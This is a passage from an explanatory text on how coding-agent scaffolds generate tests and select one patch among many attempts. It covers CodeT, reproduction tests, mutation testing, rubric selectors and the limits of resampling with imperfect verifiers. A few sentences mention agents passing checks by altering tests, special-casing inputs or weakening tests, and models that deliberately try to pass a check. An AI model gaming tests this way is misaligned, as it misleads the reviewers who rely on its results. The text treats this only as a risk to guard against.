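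Chen and colleagues state that CodeT relies on the model producing solutions and tests independently of each other, and on two wrong solutions rarely behaving the same way by chance. This example breaks both assumptions, because one misreading produced the six wrong solutions and the two wrong tests. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, since the misreading would appear in them about as often.

In the experiments, correct solutions outranked wrong ones in some exercises but not in others. One exercise asked whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 61 correct solutions passed 218 tests, while a group of 30 that mishandled the boundary passed 226. The correct group still ranked higher because it had about twice as many solutions. Another exercise used the ambiguous phrase "sum( first index value, last index value)" to mean adding the first and last numbers in a list. Four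 solutions added up the whole list instead, and they outranked three correct ones.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a randomly chosen solution from OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model was correct 47.0% of the time. CodeT raised this to 65.8%. For 92.1% of the problems, at least one of the model's 100 solutions was correct, so CodeT often failed to pick a correct solution when one was available. With a weaker model, it failed in this way on 53 of the 164 problems. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of those failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and untested corner cases, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

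Taherkhani and colleagues adapted the method to filter tests instead of solutions. Their model first writes outlines of tests without expected outputs, then completes each outline several times, and the scaffold keeps the most common completion. A step like CodeT's then selects the best solution, and the scaffold discards the tests that solution fails. The score uses the square root of the number of solutions, so that large groups count for less. Their version raised the share of valid tests by up to 39%. The square root wouldn't fix the second leap-year example, where the wrong group would still score higher, with 5 × √6 ≈ 12.2 against 3 × √4 = 6.

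### Tests written from a bug report

A bug report, unlike a programming exercise, gives the model a program that is known to be wrong in a particular way. A reproduction test that fails before the repair and passes after it is therefore much stronger evidence than a test that only passes. A test that passes on the current code may check nothing, like `assert True`. A test that fails may do so only because of a misspelled import, in which case it will still fail after the repair. If a test goes from failing to passing and gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, the repair must have changed something that the test checks.

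When the model writes the test, however, no repair exists yet, so the scaffold can confirm only that the test fails on the existing code. It can then run the test on a candidate patch, but that patch may be wrong too. For `kernS`, the sympy function that crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`, a model could write a test that expects zero and a patch that returns zero. The test would fail before the patch and pass after it, though both would be wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by checking generated tests against the developers' repair, which a scaffold working on a new bug doesn't have.

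Several systems divide the work into steps. *ReProAgent* (2026) has an agent locate the faulty code, trace how the failure occurs, plan the test's set-up and assertions, and then write and review the test. AssertFlip, which Jiang and colleagues include in their survey, begins with a test that passes on the buggy code. For `kernS`, this could be a test asserting that the call crashes. AssertFlip then reverses the assertion so that the test fails. Because the first version ran successfully, a broken set-up is unlikely to be the cause of the failure.

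*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) compares AssertFlip with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. With GPT-5-mini, 17.1% of AssertFlip's tests were invalid, against 39.2% for OpenHands. But OpenHands produced more tests overall, 464 against 263, so it still produced more valid ones, 282 against 218.

### How often generated tests are wrong

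Across both tools and two models, Filippelli and colleagues found that 435 of 994 tests were invalid, and they sorted the failures by hand. In 120 cases, the test environment wasn't set up properly, and in 101, the test used a library incorrectly. Another 58 tests checked the wrong value or condition, and only 19 failures came from misunderstanding what the bug report required. Such misunderstandings were slightly more common with the stronger model, probably because more of its tests avoided the mechanical errors.

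A test that repeats a misreading in the code is more dangerous than one with a mechanical error that stops it from running, because it lets faulty code pass instead of rejecting correct code.

Other measurements vary widely:

- Taherkhani and colleagues found that 35–51% of the tests by a small Google model, Gemma, were valid on one set of exercises. For the larger Qwen3-Coder, on another set, the figure was 54–73%.
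- *REAgent* (2026) reports that 13% of tests for real bugs were correct with plain prompting. Its own procedure averaged between 23% and 46%.
- *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran generated tests on the known solutions to HumanEval problems. Many of the tests expected the wrong behaviour. Such short functions need almost no set-up, which leaves wrong expectations as a main source of error.

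The models, tasks and definitions differ, so these figures can't be ranked against each other. But they show why a scaffold shouldn't require a patch to pass every generated test. If 70% of tests are valid and their errors are independent, a correct patch will pass all of a set of five tests only about 17% of the time.

More specific instructions can help. Filippelli and colleagues took 11 bugs for which AssertFlip had produced an invalid test and added a sentence to each bug report describing the kind of mistake AssertFlip had made. The new test was valid in 7 cases. All three wrong assertions disappeared, but only two of the six tests that had misused a library improved. The researchers already knew what had gone wrong each time, and a scaffold usually doesn't have that information.

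### Checks that need less of an oracle

A test doesn't always need an expected answer worked out in advance. The Python program below runs `isLeapYear` on random years and checks the results in two other ways.

```
from calendar import isleap
from random import randint

for _ in range(1000):
    y = randint(1, 10000)
    assert isLeapYear(y) == isleap(y)
    assert sum(isLeapYear(y + i) for i in range(400)) == 97
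```

The first assertion compares the function with `isleap`, which comes with Python. Programmers call this differential testing. It works with any input, so the computer can choose the inputs at random. The version of `isLeapYear` that handles 1900 as a special case gets other century years wrong, 74 of them in the first 10,000 years. Testing ten random years from that range would expose the fault about 7% of the time, and testing a thousand would almost always expose it.

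In an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the generated tests often included an input on which the faulty program and a reference program gave different outputs, but the tests expected the wrong output and so missed the fault. Tests written from the description alone often had fewer such inputs than tests written with the code in view, yet they caught more faults because their expected outputs were better. Comparing outputs with the reference would have caught every fault that the inputs revealed. But most new features have no reference program. If the model that wrote the code also writes the reference, it may misread the description in the same way.

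The second assertion is a property-based test, which checks something that must be true for every input. Here, the property is that any 400 consecutive years contain 97 leap years. The special-case version counts 99 or 100, so it fails wherever the count starts. Checking that leap years repeat every 400 years would be less effective, because the careless version that accepts every fourth year would pass.

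Somebody still has to know that the number is 97, and a model that follows the every-fourth-year rule would write 100. Other properties require less knowledge of the task. For example, sorting a list twice should give the same result as sorting it once, and a program that saves a file and reopens it should get the same contents back. A model is less likely to get these properties wrong, but checking them also leaves more faults undetected. A sorting function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the sorting property.

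### How to test the tests

The simplest measure of a test suite is code coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. It reveals untested code, but not whether the tests would detect a wrong answer, because a line counts as covered even if no assertion checks its result. `isLeapYear` has a single line, so any test gives it full coverage. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, most sets of tests covered more than 95% of the lines on average but missed most of the faults. Adding more tests didn't fix this. When prompted to verify its work, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as with the plain description, but they caught fewer faults.

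Mutation testing measures the ability to notice faults more directly. A tool plants a small bug in the program, called a mutant, and runs the tests. If one fails, it has caught the mutant. If none does, the suite has a gap. Take a correct version of the leap-year function:

```
def isLeapYear(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose the tool changes 400 to 200. Tests on 2024, 1900 and 2000 still pass, but the mutant wrongly accepts 1800 as a leap year, so the programmer knows to add a test for that year. Some mutants don't change the program's behaviour. For example, replacing `!= 0` with `> 0` has no effect, because a remainder after dividing by 100 is never negative in Python. No test can catch such an equivalent mutant, and a tool that doesn't detect it wastes time trying.

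Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that plants bugs of a particular type. An engineer describes a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. A language model writes a faulty version of existing code with a similar bug, and the system keeps it if it passes all the current tests. The system also prompts the model to check whether the change affects the code's behaviour, to screen out equivalent mutants. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

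In late 2024, Meta applied the system to 10,795 classes (units of code) in products such as WhatsApp and Instagram. The system planted 9,095 bugs that the existing tests missed, judged 4,660 to be real changes in behaviour, and produced 571 tests. A rule that kept only tests covering lines no existing test had run would have discarded 277 of these, although each caught a planted bug that the existing tests had missed. Engineers on two messaging products accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and considered 36% relevant to privacy. Because every test had to pass on the current code, the tests can catch future bugs but can't reveal existing ones.

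The results of mutation testing also depend on which bugs the tool plants. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) argues that planted bugs must closely resemble real faults to lead to strong tests. This could be a problem when a model plants the bugs. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests built mainly from model-generated material missed many more bugs in code written by people than in code written by models. If a model both plants the bugs and writes the tests, a high score may show only that the tests catch mistakes that models tend to make.

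More recent work uses mutation testing to compare ways of generating tests. Taherkhani and colleagues report that their filtering method raised the share of mutants caught by up to 18% and produced more valid tests.

### Do agents that write tests fix more bugs?

Agents often write tests without being told to, and this takes time and money. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how six leading models of late 2025 worked on SWE-bench Verified. Each model ran in a minimal scaffold that let it execute commands and left it to decide whether to write tests. GPT-5.2 fixed 71.8% of the bugs and created test files for only 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking fixed 63.4% and created test files for 97.6%.

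These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts. They asked two models to write new tests and two others not to, then compared each model's results with its original run on the same 500 bugs. The table also gives the change in input tokens, the units of text a model reads and providers charge for.

| Model | New instruction | Bugs fixed, before and after | Change in input tokens |
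|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in bugs fixed is statistically significant, and neither is Gemini's change in tokens. This doesn't prove that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model worked on each bug only once per prompt, and chance alone can change many outcomes. GPT-5.2 fixed the same number of bugs with both prompts, but it fixed 27 only with the new prompt and another 27 only with the old one.

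The content of the test files helps explain the small effect. They contained far more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. On the bugs it fixed, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Agents were largely using the files to see what the code did. More than half of their assertions required one exact value, the type most likely to fail if the model's predicted value is wrong.

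The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code in one-off commands. Taking away the ability to run code has a much larger effect. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, tested models on SWE-bench Verified with and without that ability, averaging three runs. Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed 69.6% of the bugs when it could run code and 59.4% when it couldn't. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figures were 80.2% and 69.5%. In the researchers' training data, attempts without running code used about 40% fewer tokens. The comparison measures all the benefits of running code together, so it can't show how much the models' own tests contribute.

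Tests matter more when the scaffold makes the agent satisfy them. In *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025), one agent proposes a patch, the scaffold runs the tests, and a separate agent investigates each failure and reports back before the next attempt. With tests written by people, TDFlow fixed 94.3% of the bugs it attempted in SWE-bench Verified, at an average cost of $1.01 each. With tests that a model wrote from the bug report, it fixed 68.0%, at an average of $4.12 each.

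The comparison exaggerates the advantage of human-written tests, because those tests were the benchmark's own grading tests, which agents don't normally see. TDFlow was therefore working directly towards passing the tests that would grade it. The researchers checked for patches that passed by altering the tests or treating their inputs as special cases, and counted the few they found as failures.

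TDFlow fixed 93.3% of the bugs for which every test the model wrote was a valid reproduction test. Han and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now writing valid tests rather than fixing the code. TDFlow's design makes this more likely, because it never revises a test after the first step, so a wrong test misdirects every later attempt. The bugs for which a model can write valid tests are also probably clearer, and it would have fixed them more often anyway.

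## How does a scaffold pick one attempt out of many?

A scaffold picks one attempt by running them all through a series of checks, some of which remove candidates and some of which rank them. Model-written tests can help even though many are wrong, because the scaffold needs only a score that tends to be higher for correct patches than for wrong ones.

### From sixteen candidates to one patch

Suppose a scaffold has a model repair `kernS`, the sympy function that crashed on `(2*x)/(x-1)`. A full selection procedure has six steps, shown here with invented numbers:

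1. The scaffold runs the model 16 times on the same bug report. The model's output is partly random, so the patches differ.
2. It runs the project's regression tests on each patch and discards four that break something.
3. It runs reproduction tests that the model has written, which check only that the crash is gone. Three patches still crash, which leaves nine.
4. It runs the nine on some more texts and groups those that give the same outputs. Six patches agree with each other, two return zero wherever the old code crashed, and one drops the denominator.
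5. It scores a patch from each group, for example by having a second model read them.
6. It submits the patch with the highest score.

The regression tests usually come early because they already exist and people wrote them. But an old test may assert the faulty behaviour, and then every correct repair fails it. Some scaffolds therefore rank patches by how many regression tests they pass, so that one bad test doesn't eliminate a correct patch. Few systems use all six steps, and some use them in a different order.

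### AlphaCode's filter and clusters

Much of this procedure goes back to AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. A contest problem comes with one or two example inputs and their correct outputs. The organisers run each submission on hidden tests and penalise incorrect submissions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the system could generate up to millions of programs per problem but submit only ten.

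The scaffold ran the programs on the example tests and discarded the ones that failed, about 99% of them. No program passed on about one problem in ten, but on many others tens of thousands did, far more than the scaffold could submit. A separate model then wrote new inputs, without expected outputs. The scaffold ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs into clusters. It submitted one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

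Clustering doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, and even an invalid input can show that two programs behave differently. CodeT also groups solutions by behaviour, but it needs the model to predict the correct outputs. AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems in its held-out set. It could submit ten programs per problem, so if the largest cluster shared a misreading, it still had nine more tries. Choosing a patch for a bug report is harder because most reports don't include tested examples and the scaffold submits only one patch.

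### Choosing by running generated tests

If a task has no examples to filter on, a scaffold can have the model write reproduction tests. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Nemotron-Cascade* with two small Nvidia models on SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, the model wrote up to 32 patches and 40 reproduction tests. The scaffold ranked the patches by how many regression tests they passed, then ran a selection of the generated tests. It submitted the patch with the highest combined pass rate, breaking ties in favour of the most common patch and then the shortest.

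The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, fixed 37.2% of the bugs with a single patch and 43.6% when the scaffold chose from 32. For 57.7% of the bugs, at least one of the 32 patches was correct. This percentage, called the attempt coverage, is the most that any method of choosing could fix. The scaffold therefore submitted a wrong patch when it had a correct one for about 14% of all the bugs. Submitting the most common patch, without using the tests, fixed 39–40%. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, fixed 43.1% with a single patch and 53.8% when the scaffold chose.

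The prompt for writing tests includes some candidate patches and an instruction to write tests that run the lines they change. This helps the tests reach the relevant code, but a test built around a wrong patch may confirm that patch's behaviour, a risk that Konstantinou and colleagues measured.

*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeMonkeys, another system from 2025, also generates tests but uses a model to help choose. A model can choose by pairwise comparison, reading two patches and picking the better one. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, while a knockout tournament takes 15. Seeing two patches side by side draws attention to where they differ, which is useful when both pass all the tests. But every comparison produces a winner, even if both patches are wrong.

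### Choosing by reading

A selector, the part of the scaffold that makes the choice, can also work without running any code. This avoids setting up a working copy of each project and its libraries. The simplest version compares the text of the patches and picks the one most similar to the others, assuming that the model's most typical answer is its best.

Another approach is to train a model to score attempts. Its training data consists of attempts by coding agents, each labelled with whether the patch passed the real tests. Given a new attempt, the scorer answers yes or no to the question of whether the patch is correct. If its log-probabilities for the two answers are *a* and *b*, the score is

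score = e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

Many of these scorers read the whole attempt, including the agent's reasoning and the output of every command it ran. That gives them more evidence than the patch alone, but an agent's confident explanation can influence their scores. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave every selector they tested only the bug report, the final patch and any tests or other material prepared for the comparison.

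Their own selector uses a rubric, a list of criteria written for one bug. An agent first explores the project's code and writes the list. The criteria cover whether the edits are confined to what the fix needs, whether the patch does what the report asks, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code is likely to run properly. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model reads each patch and marks every criterion as met or not. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

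An invented rubric for `kernS` might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Patch that returns zero | Correct patch that also edits another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives `kern` a value before every use | 3 | No | Yes |
| Returns 2x/(x−1) for the reported text | 3 | No | Yes |
| Changes only `kernS` | 2 | Yes | No |
| Leaves existing tests alone | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | 3/9 = 0.33 | 7/9 = 0.78 |

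The rubric ranks the correct patch higher, though that patch loses points for a choice that may have been reasonable. This also happens with real rubrics. When Raghavendra and colleagues scored the developers' own repairs, the average was 0.82, and the repairs repeatedly lost points on criteria about where to make the edits.

### Seven ways to choose from the same patches

Raghavendra and colleagues compared these methods on the same sets of candidate patches. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each wrote 16 patches for every bug in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, the tests and a reference patch for the similarity method. GPT-5 did any judging that required a model. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed.

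| How the scaffold chose | Runs code? | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other candidates | No | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Generated tests | Yes | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to Claude's own patch | No | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5 reads the patch and scores it | No | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | No | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| The benchmark's grading tests (attempt coverage) | Yes | 51.4 | 65.6 |

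With Qwen3-Coder's patches, the rubrics closed 56% of the gap between a random choice and the best possible one, and generated tests closed 36%. The next-best method after the rubrics was having GPT-5 read the patch with no preparation, which scored within about four points of them for both generators. The paper gives the 54.2% an uncertainty of ±2.2 points, so the rubrics' lead over this method is less secure than their lead over generated tests.

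The selector in the last row runs the grading tests, so it makes the best possible choice by the benchmark's standard. Generated tests did worse because they often fail to separate good patches from bad ones, not because running code is a poor way to choose. They have to run in the project's environment, check for the right results and fail on at least some of the wrong candidates. If all 16 patches pass, or all 16 fail, the choice among them is random. A rubric with 20 criteria rarely produces such a tie, and a mistake in one criterion changes the score only slightly.

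Reading code can also miss errors, such as the assertion in the Bun port that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. Raghavendra and colleagues got better results by simply combining the scores from generated tests and rubrics than by using either alone.

Choosing with rubrics cost about $0.29 per bug, against $0.52 with generated tests. But these results depend on a strong model guiding the choice among a weaker model's attempts. Anyone who can use Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a rubric could also ask it to fix the bug. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics for its own patches, the scaffold fixed only about 45% of the bugs, fewer than when it picked the patch most similar to the others.

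### Combining a scorer with tests

R2E-Gym, an open system for training coding agents, combines reading and running in four stages, and a later agent called DeepSWE follows the same design. Han and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. A trained scorer reads every attempt, and the scaffold keeps the better half.
2. The scaffold runs the project's regression tests on the remaining patches.
3. It runs tests that a model has written for this bug.
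4. Among the patches that survive, it submits the one to which the scorer gave the highest score at the start.

The tests can eliminate a patch that reads well but doesn't work, and the scorer can choose among patches that all pass. With 16 attempts per bug, R2E-Gym's agent improved from 34.4% to 49.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSWE improved from 42.2% to 59.0%, according to figures collected in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026).

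### Predicting the result of a test run

SWE-World predicts test results instead of running the tests. Sun and colleagues trained a model on records of real test runs to read a patch and some tests, reason through what would happen, and write a predicted test report. The scaffold requests three predictions for each candidate patch and picks the patch most often predicted to pass.

Their coding agent fixed 55.0% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when this selector chose from eight attempts. Two older scorers, which read the whole attempt and give only a yes-or-no probability, reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the selector working through the tests in detail. In a smaller experiment, training the selector to reason before its verdict raised its accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%, which supports their explanation.

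However, the comparison with the older scorers is unfair. The prompt for SWE-World's selector includes the developers' repair and the benchmark's grading tests. The paper describes the same input for choosing among attempts and doesn't mention withholding either. A scaffold working on a new bug has neither, so the 68.2% doesn't show what such a selector would achieve in ordinary use.

Even with the answer in the prompt, the selector was often wrong. In a separate check against real test runs, the version used here gave the right verdict 75.4% of the time, and about 22% of the patches it passed had failed those tests.

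### Saving work on weak attempts

For DeepSWE, Han and colleagues found that generating 16 attempts took about 850,000 tokens per bug, while the four-stage selection took more than a million. The scorer used most of the selection tokens, because it has to read every attempt from beginning to end.

Their method, LatentSift, replaces the first reading. While a model generates an attempt, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that represent what it has read and written so far. LatentSift compares these with stored states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts on other projects. For each step of a new attempt, it calculates

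margin = distance to the nearest failed state − distance to the nearest successful state

A positive margin means the step resembles past successes more than past failures. LatentSift averages the margins, giving later steps more weight, and combines the average with the output of a small trained scorer that reads the same states. The scaffold then keeps the higher-scoring half of the candidates for testing.

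On DeepSWE's attempts, LatentSift cut the tokens used for choosing by 62%, and the share of bugs fixed was 60.1%, compared with 59.3% without it. When at least one of the 16 candidates was correct, the half that LatentSift kept included a correct one 97.7% of the time. A random half did so 93.2% of the time, because many of these bugs had several correct candidates. The method works only with models whose hidden states are accessible, which excludes most commercial ones. It runs after the attempts are finished, so it reduces the computation needed for checking but not for generation.

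To reduce the amount of generation, a scaffold has to act on attempts before they finish. SWE-Search does this with tree search. It treats each step as a branching point, has a model estimate how promising each branch is, and abandons the weak ones. Ding and Zhang (2026) argue in *SWE-Replay* that such estimates are unreliable and propose reusing parts of earlier attempts instead.

SWE-Replay makes the first attempt from scratch. Each later attempt has an equal chance of starting from scratch or resuming an earlier attempt partway through. It doesn't resume attempts whose final patch broke regression tests. Among the rest, it favours points where the agent had read an unusual combination of files, and steps where the agent had reasoned at length. The scaffold restores the project's files to their state at the chosen point, and the model continues with a new step.

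With ten patches per bug, this reduced costs on SWE-bench Verified by 11% to 17%. The largest saving was with Gemini 3 Pro, where the cost fell from $2.88 to $2.38 per bug and the share of bugs fixed hardly changed, from 75.4% to 75.6%. Ding and Zhang also tried having a model judge where to resume. On a set of 50 bugs, this fixed 54%, compared with 56% for resuming at random and 60% for their own rule. The gap between the judge and random resuming is a single bug, so the test doesn't show that the judge was worse than chance. But using the judge more than doubled the cost, to $3.31 per bug.

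Any rule that abandons attempts early may discard one that is slow but correct. Some bugs require an agent to read many files, and a quick attempt may have missed the cause. Han and colleagues tested how well length predicts failure by keeping the half of the attempts that used the fewest tokens. For DeepSWE, this half included a correct patch in 94.9% of the cases where one existed, only slightly more often than a random half. The share of bugs fixed fell to 57.2%. But for the R2E-Gym agent, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps worked almost as well as LatentSift. A rule that works well for one agent may therefore reduce the number of bugs fixed by another.

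These rules had an advantage because they judged finished attempts. When LatentSift weighted every step equally, results were slightly worse for both agents, which suggests that later steps carry more information. A scaffold that stops an attempt halfway has to decide without those later steps.

### What the reviewer receives

All of these bug-repair procedures end with a single patch. The studies count a choice as successful if that patch passes the grading tests, so they don't need the scaffold to report anything about the other candidates. A reviewer would benefit from more information, including the chosen patch's test results, because a selector always ranks one candidate first, even if every candidate failed some of the tests.

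The methods differ in what they could give the reviewer. A test log lists inputs and results that anyone can reproduce. A predicted test report looks similar but records no real run, so it should be clearly labeled as a prediction. A score from hidden states is a number without an explanation. A marked rubric includes reasons, some of which concern problems the tests missed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because a function received no renderer, the component that does the drawing. A candidate patch returned a zero-size box whenever the renderer was missing. It passed all the grading tests but scored low on the rubric.

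However, many of a rubric's objections are unhelpful. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the objections to patches that passed the grading tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It classified 54% as useful, most often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual input. It classified the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the bug report or the tests.

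The discarded candidates can also help a reviewer. In the invented `kernS` example, nine patches passed every test, but three of them gave different outputs from the other six. A reviewer who sees only the winning patch and its passing tests can't see this difference. With a short note that two of the rejected patches returned zero, the reviewer would know that the tests never checked what the function should return, and could check that first.

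## How much can extra attempts gain when the check makes mistakes?

Extra attempts make it more likely that at least one candidate is correct, but they don't help identify which one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong patches, the success rate levels off below 100%. For hard bugs, it can level off so low that most accepted patches are wrong.

### Attempt coverage

If each of N attempts has an independent chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is

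attempt coverage = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

With p = 0.05, coverage is 23% after five attempts and 92% after fifty.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage grows with the number of attempts on real tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of them. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. On programming contest problems, a small Google model's coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. For many models and tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points to coverage.

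Coverage of a set of bugs grows more slowly than the formula predicts from their average success rate. If every attempt on every bug had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would cover 58% of the bugs, but Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. The average combines easy bugs that most attempts fix with hard ones that almost none do, so the formula has to be applied to each bug separately. Extra attempts may never fix some bugs. Of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, 26 had not been fixed by any of the 175 systems whose results were public in 2026.

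Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed fewer bugs (26.7%). However, this comparison relies on the benchmark's grading tests to find the correct attempts. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing answers to mathematics problems without knowing the correct ones. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most raised its success rate only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

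### The precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates the chance of submitting a correct candidate from three probabilities:

- p is the chance that an attempt is correct.
- t is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt.
- f is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt.

An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability s = a + f(1 − p).

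Suppose the scaffold makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. It submits something with probability 1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>. Whatever it submits is correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Multiplying these gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling.

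Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. For a bug with p = 0.30, a = 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 and s = 0.285 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.355, so the ceiling, a/s, is about 80%. For a harder bug with p = 0.05, the ceiling is about 33%.

| Attempts | Coverage, p = 0.30 | Success, p = 0.30 | Coverage, p = 0.05 | Success, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 71% | 23% | 18% |
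| 10 | 97% | 79% | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 92% | 33% |

For the easier bug, five attempts bring the chance of a correct patch most of the way to its maximum. For the harder one, two out of three patches that reach the reviewer are wrong, whether the AI makes one attempt or fifty. Extra attempts only change how often the reviewer receives a patch, so the chance of receiving a wrong one rises from 9.5% with one attempt to 67% with fifty.

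Writing the ceiling as odds makes it easier to see what would raise it:

odds that an accepted patch is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The verifier in the example multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Halving f doubles those odds, which raises the easier bug's ceiling from 80% to 89% and the harder bug's from 33% to 50%. Raising t from 0.95 to 1 lifts the harder bug's ceiling only from 33% to about 34%.

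With enough attempts, it can be worth rejecting many correct patches to keep out wrong ones. Suppose a stricter verifier accepts only half of the correct patches but just 2% of the wrong ones. On the harder bug, it succeeds 11% of the time with five attempts, compared with 18% for the original verifier. With fifty attempts, it succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 33%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise argues that when several unreliable verifiers are combined and there are many candidates, each verifier can reject some correct ones as long as those it accepts are reliably correct.

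### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong attempt. Neither assumption is quite true. As in the second CodeT example, many attempts can share the same misreading, and a test that misses it in one attempt will miss it in the others. Fifty attempts may then help no more than a few independent ones. Iyengar doesn't model such near-duplicates and warns that they could bias the results, especially when N is large. The formula also doesn't account for models that deliberately try to pass the check.

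Both p and f vary from task to task. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the example tests that come with contest problems, no wrong programs passed on most problems, but many passed on a few problems. The ceiling is therefore close to 100% for some tasks and very low for others, and a scaffold usually can't detect which kind of task it is working on.

### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

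A cheap model with a good test suite could replace an expensive one if extra attempts made up for its weakness. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems used to evaluate CodeT. They had each model write at least 200 solutions per problem and accepted those that passed the original tests. They then ran the accepted solutions on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same problems, and counted any that failed as false acceptances.

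One problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted each number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the solution passed.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. With these tests, many of the weaker models could never match the accuracy that GPT-4o achieved with one unfiltered attempt, however many attempts they made. The result was similar on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. Problems with poor tests accounted for most of the effect, so better tests would narrow the gap.

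Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong solution does harm. They gave one point for a correct solution and none for submitting nothing, and subtracted a penalty for a wrong solution that passed the check. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even if attempts cost nothing. With a penalty of four points, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they compared in detail.

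To explain this, they built a simple model with two types of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In it, the language model succeeds on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones, and 42% of tasks are hard. The verifier accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table gives the chances for each attempt, assuming the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones.

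| Attempt | Task is hard | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. By the third attempt, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong than correct. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the scaffold should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the scaffold should stop after one, and if it does ten times as much, the scaffold should make no attempts.

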